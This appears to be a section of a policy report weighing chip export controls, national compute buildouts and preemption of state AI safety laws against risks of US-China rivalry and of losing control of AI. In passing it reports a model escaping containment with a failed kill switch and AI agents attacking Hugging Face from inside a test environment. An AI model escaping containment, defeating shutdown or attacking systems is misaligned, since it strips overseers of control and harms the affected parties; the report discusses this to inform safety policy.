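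### The case that controls make AI safer

If misalignment is a real problem, the best argument for chip export controls is that they make it less risky for a developer to slow down. A developer that wants to stay in control will have to do so if automated AI research makes capabilities rise faster than anyone can test them. If it slows down alone, it may lose its place to a less careful rival, but controls hold the other country back at the same time.

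Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts most of these steps. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI. But he is convinced that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. His plan combines safety coordination with China, embedded evaluators and speed limits with "holding the line on export controls". Rhodium Group states the conclusion more bluntly. On this view, the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down in parallel, so export controls should be as strict as possible.

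On Rhodium's numbers, American firms with a 12-fold advantage in compute could move half of theirs from building stronger models to safety research and wider use of existing models. The other half would still be 6 times China's compute, which is the advantage they would have had without strict enforcement. With a 3-fold advantage, the same shift would leave them with only 1.5 times China's compute, and few governments would accept that.

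Controls could also reduce the risk without any American restraint. If fewer developers have enough compute to train the most powerful systems, an accident can begin in fewer places. Chinese commentators expect the controls to have roughly this effect. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a forecast that tighter chip access and limits on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst quoted in the article, agrees that the gap could last for quite some time. He expects China to do better at making practical AI cheap and widely available. If he is right, the controls would push Chinese developers away from the riskiest research and toward wider use of existing AI,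 which is close to what supporters of pacing want from everyone.

This benefit is limited because a developer short of compute may also cut back on safety tests, which use the same chips as training. In the race models discussed earlier, a developer that is behind but still hopes to win is tempted to take large risks. Controls are therefore safest when they leave a rival too far behind to hope to win, which leaky controls are unlikely to do.

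The third benefit is bargaining power. China wants chips, or at least wanted them, and Washington could offer them in return for verified limits on both sides. But this argument conflicts with the one for keeping the controls in place, because Beijing has no reason to make concessions to lift controls that Washington has promised never to lift. Supporters of controls have to choose, at least at the margin, between using them to slow China down and using them to reach an agreement with it.

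Amodei and Huang have opposing commercial interests in this debate, because the controls restrain Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while Huang's company sells the chips. These interests don't settle the argument, but they are a reason to look for evidence beyond the two men's predictions.

### The case that controls make AI more dangerous

Critics make three separate claims, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

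The first objection, raised by Huang and other technology executives, is that tighter controls push China to make its own chips and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Huang has called giving up the Chinese market a disservice to his country. Analysts in the Global Times article also expect a long halt in H200 sales to speed up China's shift to domestic chips, and they note that processors from Huawei and Cambricon can already do much of the work of running trained models.

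The evidence in the same article is weaker than it may seem. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, increased its monthly capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but that figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is weak evidence about the most advanced ones. Xiang says the best lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, remain a bottleneck. The United States restricts chipmaking equipment under separate parts of the same policy. These restrictions directly affect how fast China can raise its own output, which Rhodium treats as uncertain. A planner who worries about Chinese self-reliance might therefore do better to protect the equipment controls than to sell more chips.

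Evidence also suggests that China was seeking self-reliance anyway. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while Chinese firms try to develop their own chips. Rhodium likewise finds that Beijing is trying to do without American chips and will keep trying under a muddled policy. Chinese buyers had not turned away altogether, since sales reached $2.4 billion in one quarter. But if sales had been enough to keep China dependent, orders should have risen sharply once sales became legal. The 2022 controls may have started the drive for self-reliance, but loosening them now probably would not end it.

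In a misalignment future, Chinese self-reliance in chips would make it harder for Washington to monitor and restrict China's AI development, which people debating market share tend to overlook. If Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies, Washington can see roughly how much they use and can cut them off in an emergency. It could do neither if they used chips that China designs, makes and houses at home. Any later agreement to limit the largest training runs would also be harder to verify if American officials didn't know how many chips China had. But keeping that visibility means Chinese developers get more compute in the meantime, which is why Rhodium's transactional policy shrinks the lead.

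The second claim is that controls signal hostility, which would be a serious drawback if China is not yet racing, as Rendall and colleagues suspect. The evidence so far is mainly Beijing's behavior since the November rule.

The third claim is that controls protect a lead which American companies then use to go faster. Amodei partly concedes this. He sees a tension in his own strategy, because a safety-minded company has more influence when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. American officials rarely describe the lead as time for safety work. Bessent called it the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, and if the lead is needed for defense, American companies can't give it up to make time for safety work.

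Controls also don't reduce competition among American companies. If one laboratory takes three months to test a model, the firm most likely to overtake it is another American laboratory with the same access to chips. No company can use even a very long lead over China to slow down unless its domestic competitors slow down too.

### Beijing's answer and the talks that continued

Beijing answered within a day. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's technology industries. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry goes further and threatens countermeasures if the United States insists on "going its own way", but says it hopes to settle the dispute through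 consultation.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect, and discussed AI despite the dispute over chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up basic safeguards and talked about superintelligence without defining it. According to Bessent, they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting, although the dispute remained unresolved.

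This is fairly good evidence against the strongest form of the hostility argument, that controls make any cooperation on AI impossible. In September, four years after the first chip controls, the two governments had also agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

The evidence is weaker for the cooperation that would matter most. None of these agreements requires either country to slow down or open its laboratories to inspection, so they were easy to sign. Both leaders also had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, including a trade truce that was due to expire in January. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the relationship. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that Washington was less willing to cooperate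 than Beijing that week.

Both Chinese ministries accused Washington of departing from what the two leaders had already agreed. Whether or not the charge is fair, a mutual limit on AI development would require each side to trust the other to keep its promises, and a major new restriction three days before a summit makes that harder. Washington could impose the same control with less damage to trust by giving notice and saying what would lead it to relax the rule.

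### How near superintelligence is

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, say the right policy depends on how near superintelligence is. Rhodium Group describes the policy disagreement in terms of automated research. One camp expects AI that builds its own successors to quickly give the frontrunner a decisive lead, while the other expects its effects to arrive gradually, as with earlier advances.

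Which effects of the controls matter most depends on when superintelligence arrives. A chip industry takes years to build, so if superintelligence is near, controls slow China before it can replace American chips. In Rhodium's estimates, strict enforcement doubles the American advantage in 2027, and Chinese output becomes the dominant factor only toward 2030. If superintelligence is ten or fifteen years away, China has time to build its own supply. The controls would then provide little advantage when it mattered, while the loss of influence and goodwill would last.

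This argument works well for a rivalry future. It is less reassuring in a misalignment future, because the short timelines that make the lead most valuable also leave the least time to ensure that anyone uses it for safety. If automated research arrives in 2027, Congress would have to write and pass rules for a slowdown within months. Without those rules, strict controls would give American companies their largest advantage just when they had the strongest commercial reasons to hurry. On longer timelines the controls achieve less, but governments have more time to negotiate verified limits and may not need the controls as much.

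Planners can't be sure when research will be automated, so they have to consider the harm each policy would do if they guess wrong. Unnecessary controls reduce sales and give China a reason to stop relying on foreign chips. But if exported chips turn out to matter, BIS can refuse new licenses but can't recall chips already installed in Chinese data centers. This favors stricter controls for the next few years, when uncertainty about automated research is greatest. It also favors the rented access in Rhodium's transactional policy over chip sales, because a cloud company can end a rental.

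### What would commit the leader

Whether export controls lower the risk of losing control of AI depends heavily on how American developers use the lead. Suppose the controls give them six extra months, but also add 2 percentage points to the risk by making the rival hurry and an agreement harder to reach. Suppose also that each month spent on safety lowers the risk by 1 point, and each month spent building stronger systems raises it by half a point. The controls would then lower the risk by 4 points if developers spent all six months on safety, and raise it by 5 points if they spent them all on stronger systems. These figures are invented, but the structure of the problem is realistic.

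| Extra months spent on safety | Extra months spent on stronger systems | Change in the chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4 points lower |
| 3 | 3 | half a point higher |
| 0 | 6 | 5 points higher |

Under these assumptions, the controls reduce the danger only if developers spend more than about 56% of the extra time on safety. If Beijing would have acted the same way without the controls, the 2-point increase in danger disappears and the required share falls to a third. The share stays above zero because time spent on stronger systems also adds danger. A planner who thinks that time would be harmless would count any amount of safety work as a gain.

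Very little now determines what share of the time gained through export controls goes to safety. The November rule places duties on data centers, chip factories and exporters, but it does not govern how American laboratories use the advantage it protects. Amodei reports that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and he wants Congress to make his company's voluntary steps law for all developers. Such a law would supply the missing commitment. Until it exists, competing companies will each decide how many of the months gained go to safety.

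Chip controls are therefore a strong measure if the main danger is rivalry, but if it is misalignment, their value depends on how American developers use the extra time. The controls become close to no-regret if those developers have a binding duty to slow down and test when automated research crosses an agreed threshold. Without such a duty, supporters of the controls would have to show that companies would choose to spend the time on safety anyway.

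## National compute and energy buildouts

A national buildout speeds up a country's AI development by helping its companies get more chips, data centers and electricity, whereas export controls slow a rival's. A buildout easily meets the Institute for Progress's criteria for a low-regret measure. If misalignment proves to be a serious problem, though, its value depends on how closely the pace of AI progress follows compute and on who decides how to use the new capacity.

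### The size of the buildout

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centers worldwide to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is double the current level and equal to the output of about 114 large nuclear reactors running continuously. The figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

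Electricity totals understate how fast AI is growing. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April, estimates that data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025, while AI-focused ones used 50% more. Newer chips also compute faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their combined computing power doubled. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

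The IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). If all of them ran at full power all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, not far below the 485 that all the world's data centers used in 2025. The largest AI data center today is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Most of the investment is private. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026.

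The federal government's role is mainly to remove obstacles. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to open federal land to them, and the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The order also revoked one by President Biden that had tied the use of federal land to security requirements. At the end of September 2026, after meeting the heads of the leading AI companies, Trump repeated his support for data centers and said that communities should oppose them only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

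Faster permits may save less time than their supporters hope, because permits are only one of the obstacles. The IEA also describes slow grid connections and shortages of gas turbines and of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. It expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Some American developers are building their own gas plants to avoid waiting for the grid, but a reliable supply takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center needs.

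### From more compute to faster progress

More compute speeds up AI development in several ways:

1. **Larger training runs.** A developer with four times the chips can put four times the compute into a model in the same number of months. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable.
2. **More experiments.** Researchers try out new training methods on small models first. With more chips, they can run more of these tests at once.
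3. **More AI researchers.** AI agents that write code and run experiments need chips too. Doubling the chips set aside for them doubles the number that can work in parallel.

The third effect makes compute matter more as research becomes automated. Suppose research speed is L^(1/3) × C^(2/3), where L is research labor and C is the compute available for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, drawing on a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, estimates that research staff would have to work about 8 times faster to double overall progress. The weights fit this estimate because the cube root of 8 is 2.

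If people do all the research, doubling the chips makes research about 1.6 times as fast, because the number of researchers stays the same. If AI agents do the research, the new chips run twice as many agents and experiments, and research goes twice as fast according to the formula. This is an overestimate, since two agents working in parallel rarely achieve as much as one working at double speed. Even so, a gigawatt of computing capacity will probably speed up progress more if it opens after research has been automated than if it opens before.

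### Whether automated research is already speeding things up

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress. Partial automation is well under way. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code per day as before, although the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

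Test scores are a better measure. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's results. Scores rose by 15.5 points a year before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterward, which is 1.86 times as fast. Moving the dividing point one model later, to Opus 4.6, raises the new rate to 67.4 points a year, more than four times the rate before it, so the estimate depends heavily on one strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. A reader's comment under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was still on the older trend.

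METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, compute and staffing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

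Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) dates the acceleration differently. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress among reasoning models was two to three times as fast as among older models. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

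Epoch AI and Anthropic therefore agree that progress is faster than it was in 2023, but they disagree about whether it sped up again after the switch to reasoning models in 2024. As of August, only Anthropic's index showed a second speedup. METR's analysis reproduces part of the gap, because its estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains and make 1.4 the better figure. Or other companies may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case 1.9 may be more accurate.

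The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. When Mythos Preview appeared, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have raised its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring future capabilities forward without making later progress faster. METR is now confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If that is right, progress can speed up without a faster buildout, and a country could not stop the acceleration by refusing to build. But AI systems that do research still need chips, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

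Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is weaker for open-ended work, and few outsiders can check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, a small example of race pressure reducing outside scrutiny.

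Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. In November the company told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

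Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates the trend to full automation in less than a year, but grants that bottlenecks may appear or the estimates may be wrong. If the extrapolation holds, data centers permitted now could open after research is largely automated, when extra compute speeds up progress most.

### The security case for building at home

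In a rivalry future, the buildout adds to the American advantage in compute and locates the new capacity in the United States. Location matters because attackers have already targeted data centers in conflict zones, as the IEA notes. The US government can guard and inspect a domestic site and cut off its power in an emergency. It has much less control over a site abroad, even if an American company owns it.

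The most detailed proposal for securing these buildouts came from the Institute for Progress in 2025. Its analysts argue that huge investments in data centers are worth much less if a rival can steal the resulting models or sabotage the sites. Developers know this, but one that spends enough to keep out state-backed hackers risks falling behind competitors that don't. The Institute therefore proposed Special Compute Zones for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits, give the zones priority for scarce equipment such as turbines, and help finance new power plants. In return, companies would have to meet strict security standards. The support is meant to keep good security from putting them at a disadvantage.

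The case for resilience is more mixed. A 5-gigawatt cluster is easier to guard than fifty small ones, but it is also a better target. Its power equipment depends on inputs from a few producers, notably in China, and recent trade restrictions have affected some of these inputs. A rival could therefore delay a buildout meant to reduce dependence on that rival.

To be no-regret, the buildout also has to be worthwhile if AI progress levels off. Power lines and power plants would still be useful, since factories and electric cars need electricity too. AI chips lose their value within a few years and have few other uses, so only the energy part of the buildout is low-regret in that case. Even that part has drawbacks. Gas will supply around 60% of American data centers' electricity by 2030, according to Kitson, and the IEA expects emissions from data centers worldwide to rise by 70%. New demand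 may also raise electricity prices where supply is tight, though it can lower them where a grid has spare capacity.

### Why the buildout could raise the risk of losing control

The most direct danger is that more compute brings powerful systems sooner and leaves less time to learn how to control them. Companies would build most of these sites without government help, so a planner should count only the gigawatts added or months saved by federal permits and land. The benefits in a future of rivalry shrink by the same proportion.

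A buildout also makes it harder to slow AI development later. The IEA reports that data center investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so they depend on capital markets. Lenders want their payments on schedule even if a model fails a safety test. Suppose a company buys chips for $30 billion that lose their value evenly over five years. Leaving them idle for six months would waste $3 billion, before interest. Switching them from training to customer service would avoid much of that loss, so the sunk cost discourages a shutdown more than a change of use, though investors who paid for next year's better models will resist both.

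Companies can still pause training. TechSpot reported that OpenAI did so after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. But it is much easier for one company to pause after an obvious failure than for the whole industry to slow down over a warning sign that experts dispute.

Other states may also feel they have to match the US buildout. It is very hard to hide, since the IEA tracks AI sites by satellite, and a foreign government that sees a 5-gigawatt cluster under construction can't tell whether its purpose is commercial or military. The Centre for Future Generations recommends Special Compute Zones for Europe, and each new zone would strengthen the argument in Washington for building more. Nobody has measured this effect, and commercial demand would push many countries to build even if the United States did not. The effect is probably strongest for publicly announced national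 projects, because rivals will see them as deliberate government strategy.

### Compute for safety research and the claim that buildings are neutral

Supporters correctly reply that safety researchers need compute too. AI can now do some of the research. The Institute for Progress describes a test on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23%, with a similar budget of five to seven days. A country with more chips could run many more such projects.

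Whether a buildout would be safer depends on the share of compute that goes to safety. Suppose developers divide all their compute between capabilities and safety, and AI reaches a dangerous threshold after they have spent 100 units on capabilities.

| Compute per year | Share for safety | Months until the threshold | Safety compute used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 5% | 25 | 5.3 units |
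| 100 units | 5% | 13 | 5.3 units |
| 50 units | 20% | 30 | 25 units |
| 100 units | 20% | 15 | 25 units |

Doubling the compute adds nothing to the safety work completed before the threshold, because safety and capabilities work speed up together. It also halves the time people have to read the results, argue about them and change the rules. Raising the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 20% almost quintuples the safety work at either level of compute. The calculation assumes that developers keep this share fixed as they grow. The reply would be stronger if cheap, plentiful chips led them to increase it.

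Running existing models for customers such as hospitals and software firms, unlike training new ones, needn't bring the threshold closer. It does little harm if AI turns out to be misaligned, although the revenue pays for the next training run.

Another common reply, that buildings are neutral until someone decides what to run in them, holds for a transmission line or a power plant that feeds the public grid. It is a weak defense of a campus that a frontier developer finances to train its own models, because the company has already decided what to run there. Whoever pays for a data center usually chooses its first use, so a government that wants a different use has to say so before construction starts.

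The Institute for Progress objects to a recently proposed ban on AI data centers because the ban would slow AI research and deny people the compute to solve other problems. Its analysts think a public backlash may lead to hasty measures like this one if governments have prepared nothing better.

### The stored-up jump

The most serious objection to holding compute back is that it could make a later jump more sudden. Suppose governments freeze the size of the largest training runs for two years while companies keep adding chips. If the world's compute doubled every seven months, it would grow about elevenfold during the freeze. If the freeze collapsed, a developer could increase its largest run elevenfold almost immediately. Safety researchers would have had two extra years, but they would face a system far beyond anything they had studied.

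This argument counts against freezing training while construction continues. It counts much less against building more slowly, since nobody can suddenly use chips that haven't been built. If compute doubled every 14 months, it would grow by a factor of about 3.3 during the same freeze, instead of 11. A country that expects to need a pause therefore makes the jump after it larger by building fast. Supporters of the buildout can't consistently defend it by citing the danger of a jump unless they assume no pause will ever happen.

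Slower construction would not remove the problem, because researchers would keep finding better training methods and could apply them all at once when the limit ended. Another country might also keep building. Moving chips from training to serving customers, as the Institute for Progress suggests for a period of high risk, doesn't shrink the stockpile available for training, because a company can switch them back quickly. The better safeguard is to lift any limit in stages. If governments let the largest training run grow by half every six months, an elevenfold increase would take about three years.

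A buildout can also cause jumps without a pause. By Todd's account, Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. At one doubling every seven months, that is about 16 months of growth at once. A similar jump can happen when a very large site opens and its owner uses all of it for one training run. Conditions on how quickly a new site may scale up its largest run would make sense even for planners who oppose any slowdown in the average pace.

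### Conditions that would change the answer

Governments can attach conditions when they grant permits, land or grid connections. Several would change how a buildout performs in the two futures.

| Condition | Rivalry future | Misalignment future |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Stop a rival from stealing models or sabotaging the site | Help contain a misaligned model, if they also restrict what leaves the site |
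| Monitoring of use | Reveals foreign customers who rent the chips | Reveals when a very large training run or automated research begins |
| A share reserved for safety work | Costs some speed | Adds safety work before each new threshold |

Security standards are the easiest to justify because they help in both futures. But fences and background checks against foreign spies would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which started inside a test environment. A site also needs controls on its outgoing traffic and a way to shut down a model that its operators no longer trust.

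Monitoring is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on the results. It could give a government detailed knowledge of private research, which is a reason to limit it to very large runs. Reserving a share of compute for safety research is the hardest measure to enforce. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so a company could meet its quota by relabeling product work as safety, without changing what it does. An outside body would have to decide what counts as safety research.

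Federal policy has moved away from such conditions. The Biden order that tied federal land to security requirements is no longer in force. The Institute's Special Compute Zones are still a proposal, and they would require security but would not set aside a share for safety. In the voluntary agreement that Trump announced in September 2026, companies promise internal controls and outside audits of their models. TechSpot found no penalties in it, and companies apparently may choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. The agreement covers how companies run their models, and Trump's support for new data centers came alongside it without conditions.

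The IEA suggests that grid operators give faster connections to data centers that agree to cut their demand when the grid is under strain. A government could offer a similar bargain for safety, with a quicker permit or connection for a developer that accepts security standards, reports its largest runs and sets aside compute for outside safety researchers. Companies will accept a lot to avoid a long wait for a grid connection, which gives officials considerable leverage, but most of it disappears once the site has power. Governments therefore have reason to settle the conditions before approving the next round of sites. New transmission lines can go ahead without these conditions.

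## Loosening AI safety rules to stay competitive

Loosening safety rules is the cheapest way for a government to try to lengthen its lead, since it takes no chips, power plants or export inspectors. In the United States the dispute is mostly about preemption, the principle that a valid federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can replace the states' rules with a national one, or it can forbid the states to legislate without setting a national rule.

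The security argument for preempting state AI laws is that safety rules make American developers spend time and money that their Chinese competitors don't have to spend. Fifty states can each add their own rules, so the burden could grow until China takes the lead. If that is right, loosening the rules helps in a future of US-China rivalry and saves money in any other, so it can pass for a no-regret measure.

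### Two failed bans and a stalemate

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year pause on state AI laws into a budget bill. Supporters cut the pause to five years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told federal agencies to avoid sending AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules. Republicans tried again to block state AI laws in November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

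President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband grants. An executive order can't override a state law, so the order also asked for a proposal that Congress could pass. The White House published one in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the proposal would bar states from regulating AI development, which it treats as "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would let them enforce general laws against fraud or harm to children.

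In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, the first serious attempt to pair preemption with federal safety duties. A Senate group followed in September with a stricter plan, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stopped by the end of that month. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee in charge, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

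By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws. The next Congress may want tougher rules, but Trump can veto them. Londono (2026) sees this as an opening for light federal rules that both sides could accept, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. The same situation could just as easily lead to another year without a federal law, which would leave the state laws in place.

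### What the state laws require

Three states regulate frontier developers directly. Their laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations and set the strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect model weights and decide on internal use. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

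| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 | Not introduced |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation, counted daily |
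| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Within a year of enactment, then every six months |

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and the report can come out on the same day as the model. The laws also don't set a required level of safety, so a company with a poor framework can comply as long as it publishes the framework.

### What compliance costs

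In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much AI safety rules would cost companies. He put the budgets of two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities at $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work in-house, since it pays higher salaries. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the rules that safety advocates were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits.

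Alexander put American compute at ten times China's, then applied the 2% to that advantage. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best without the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

If the world's AI compute doubles every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer that falls behind by these percentages catches up in a few days or weeks.

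| Extra cost of training | A 10-fold advantage becomes | Time needed to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99-fold | about 7 hours |
| 1% | 9.9-fold | about 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8-fold | about 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | about 4 weeks |

Alexander openly sides with the safety advocates, and his 1% estimate comes from unnamed insiders. Public budgets give a rough independent check. The June draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would write the rules and license the auditors, $100 million a year. That is about 0.025% of the more than $400 billion that the largest technology companies invested in 2025. It excludes the companies' own paperwork and audits, but those would have to cost about 40 times as much as CAISI's budget to reach even 1%. Alexander's conclusion also holds if training is much cheaper. If a training run cost only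 $1 billion, $25 million of testing would add 2.5%, or about a week.

### Whether such rules could decide the race

On these numbers, existing state laws can't decide a race in which the leader is a year or more ahead. Chip policy matters far more. Alexander cites Institute for Progress projections that smuggling alone would cut the American advantage in new compute from 31 times to 10 times, and that open sales of advanced chips would cut it to about 2 times. He finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, such as White House adviser David Sacks, also wanted to loosen chip controls.

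The rules might even help the United States stay ahead. California's law makes developers describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and a stolen model would shrink the US lead by much more than six days. Alexander also thinks that if the United States visibly took safety seriously, it would strengthen the position of Chinese officials who want to do the same.

His argument is weaker for rules on how people use AI. China hopes to make up for weaker models by putting AI into factories, schools and drones faster, and rules that deter hospitals or small firms from using AI could help it do so. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required yearly assessments from institutions that use AI to make decisions. Oddly, the June draft would preempt laws on developing models, which by this reasoning hurt competitiveness least, but not laws on using them.

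A rule that delays releases would also cost developers more than one that requires paperwork. The Senate plan of September included a power for the government to block models it judged unsafe, possibly for months. But blocking a model doesn't move China's laboratories forward. The developer loses revenue and the public loses the use of the model, but the developer still has the weights and can carry on with research.

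Having no rules can lead to more disruptive government action than having some. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The administration had spent months opposing safety rules, but it had now in effect started licensing models, and the company had no procedure for responding. Alexander had warned in 2025 that governments overreact after a catastrophe, and that small rules passed early could prevent heavier ones later.

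### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption have better arguments than the race with China. One is that state rules could come to conflict. The conflict is small now, because a company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 when lives are at stake, meets all three deadlines. But every legislature can add its own definitions, and a model is the same product in every state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. It suggests that the modest laws could serve as a blueprint for a single federal standard.

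Some state laws are also poorly targeted. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, so it applies to volunteers who release free models as well as to OpenAI. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists AB 2013 among the laws the June draft would override.

The strongest argument for federal rules is that Washington could regulate AI better than the states. Charlie Bullock, who studies the legal side of AI risk, says that Illinois auditors will work for the companies they audit, under a law that requires only "generally accepted" standards. Auditors will compete to be the least demanding, and the state has no explicit power to write stricter rules. The June draft would have CAISI license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of those who fail. It would also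 let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for published frameworks. California can't set such a minimum, and Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's company, whose cursory and general framework is enough to comply.

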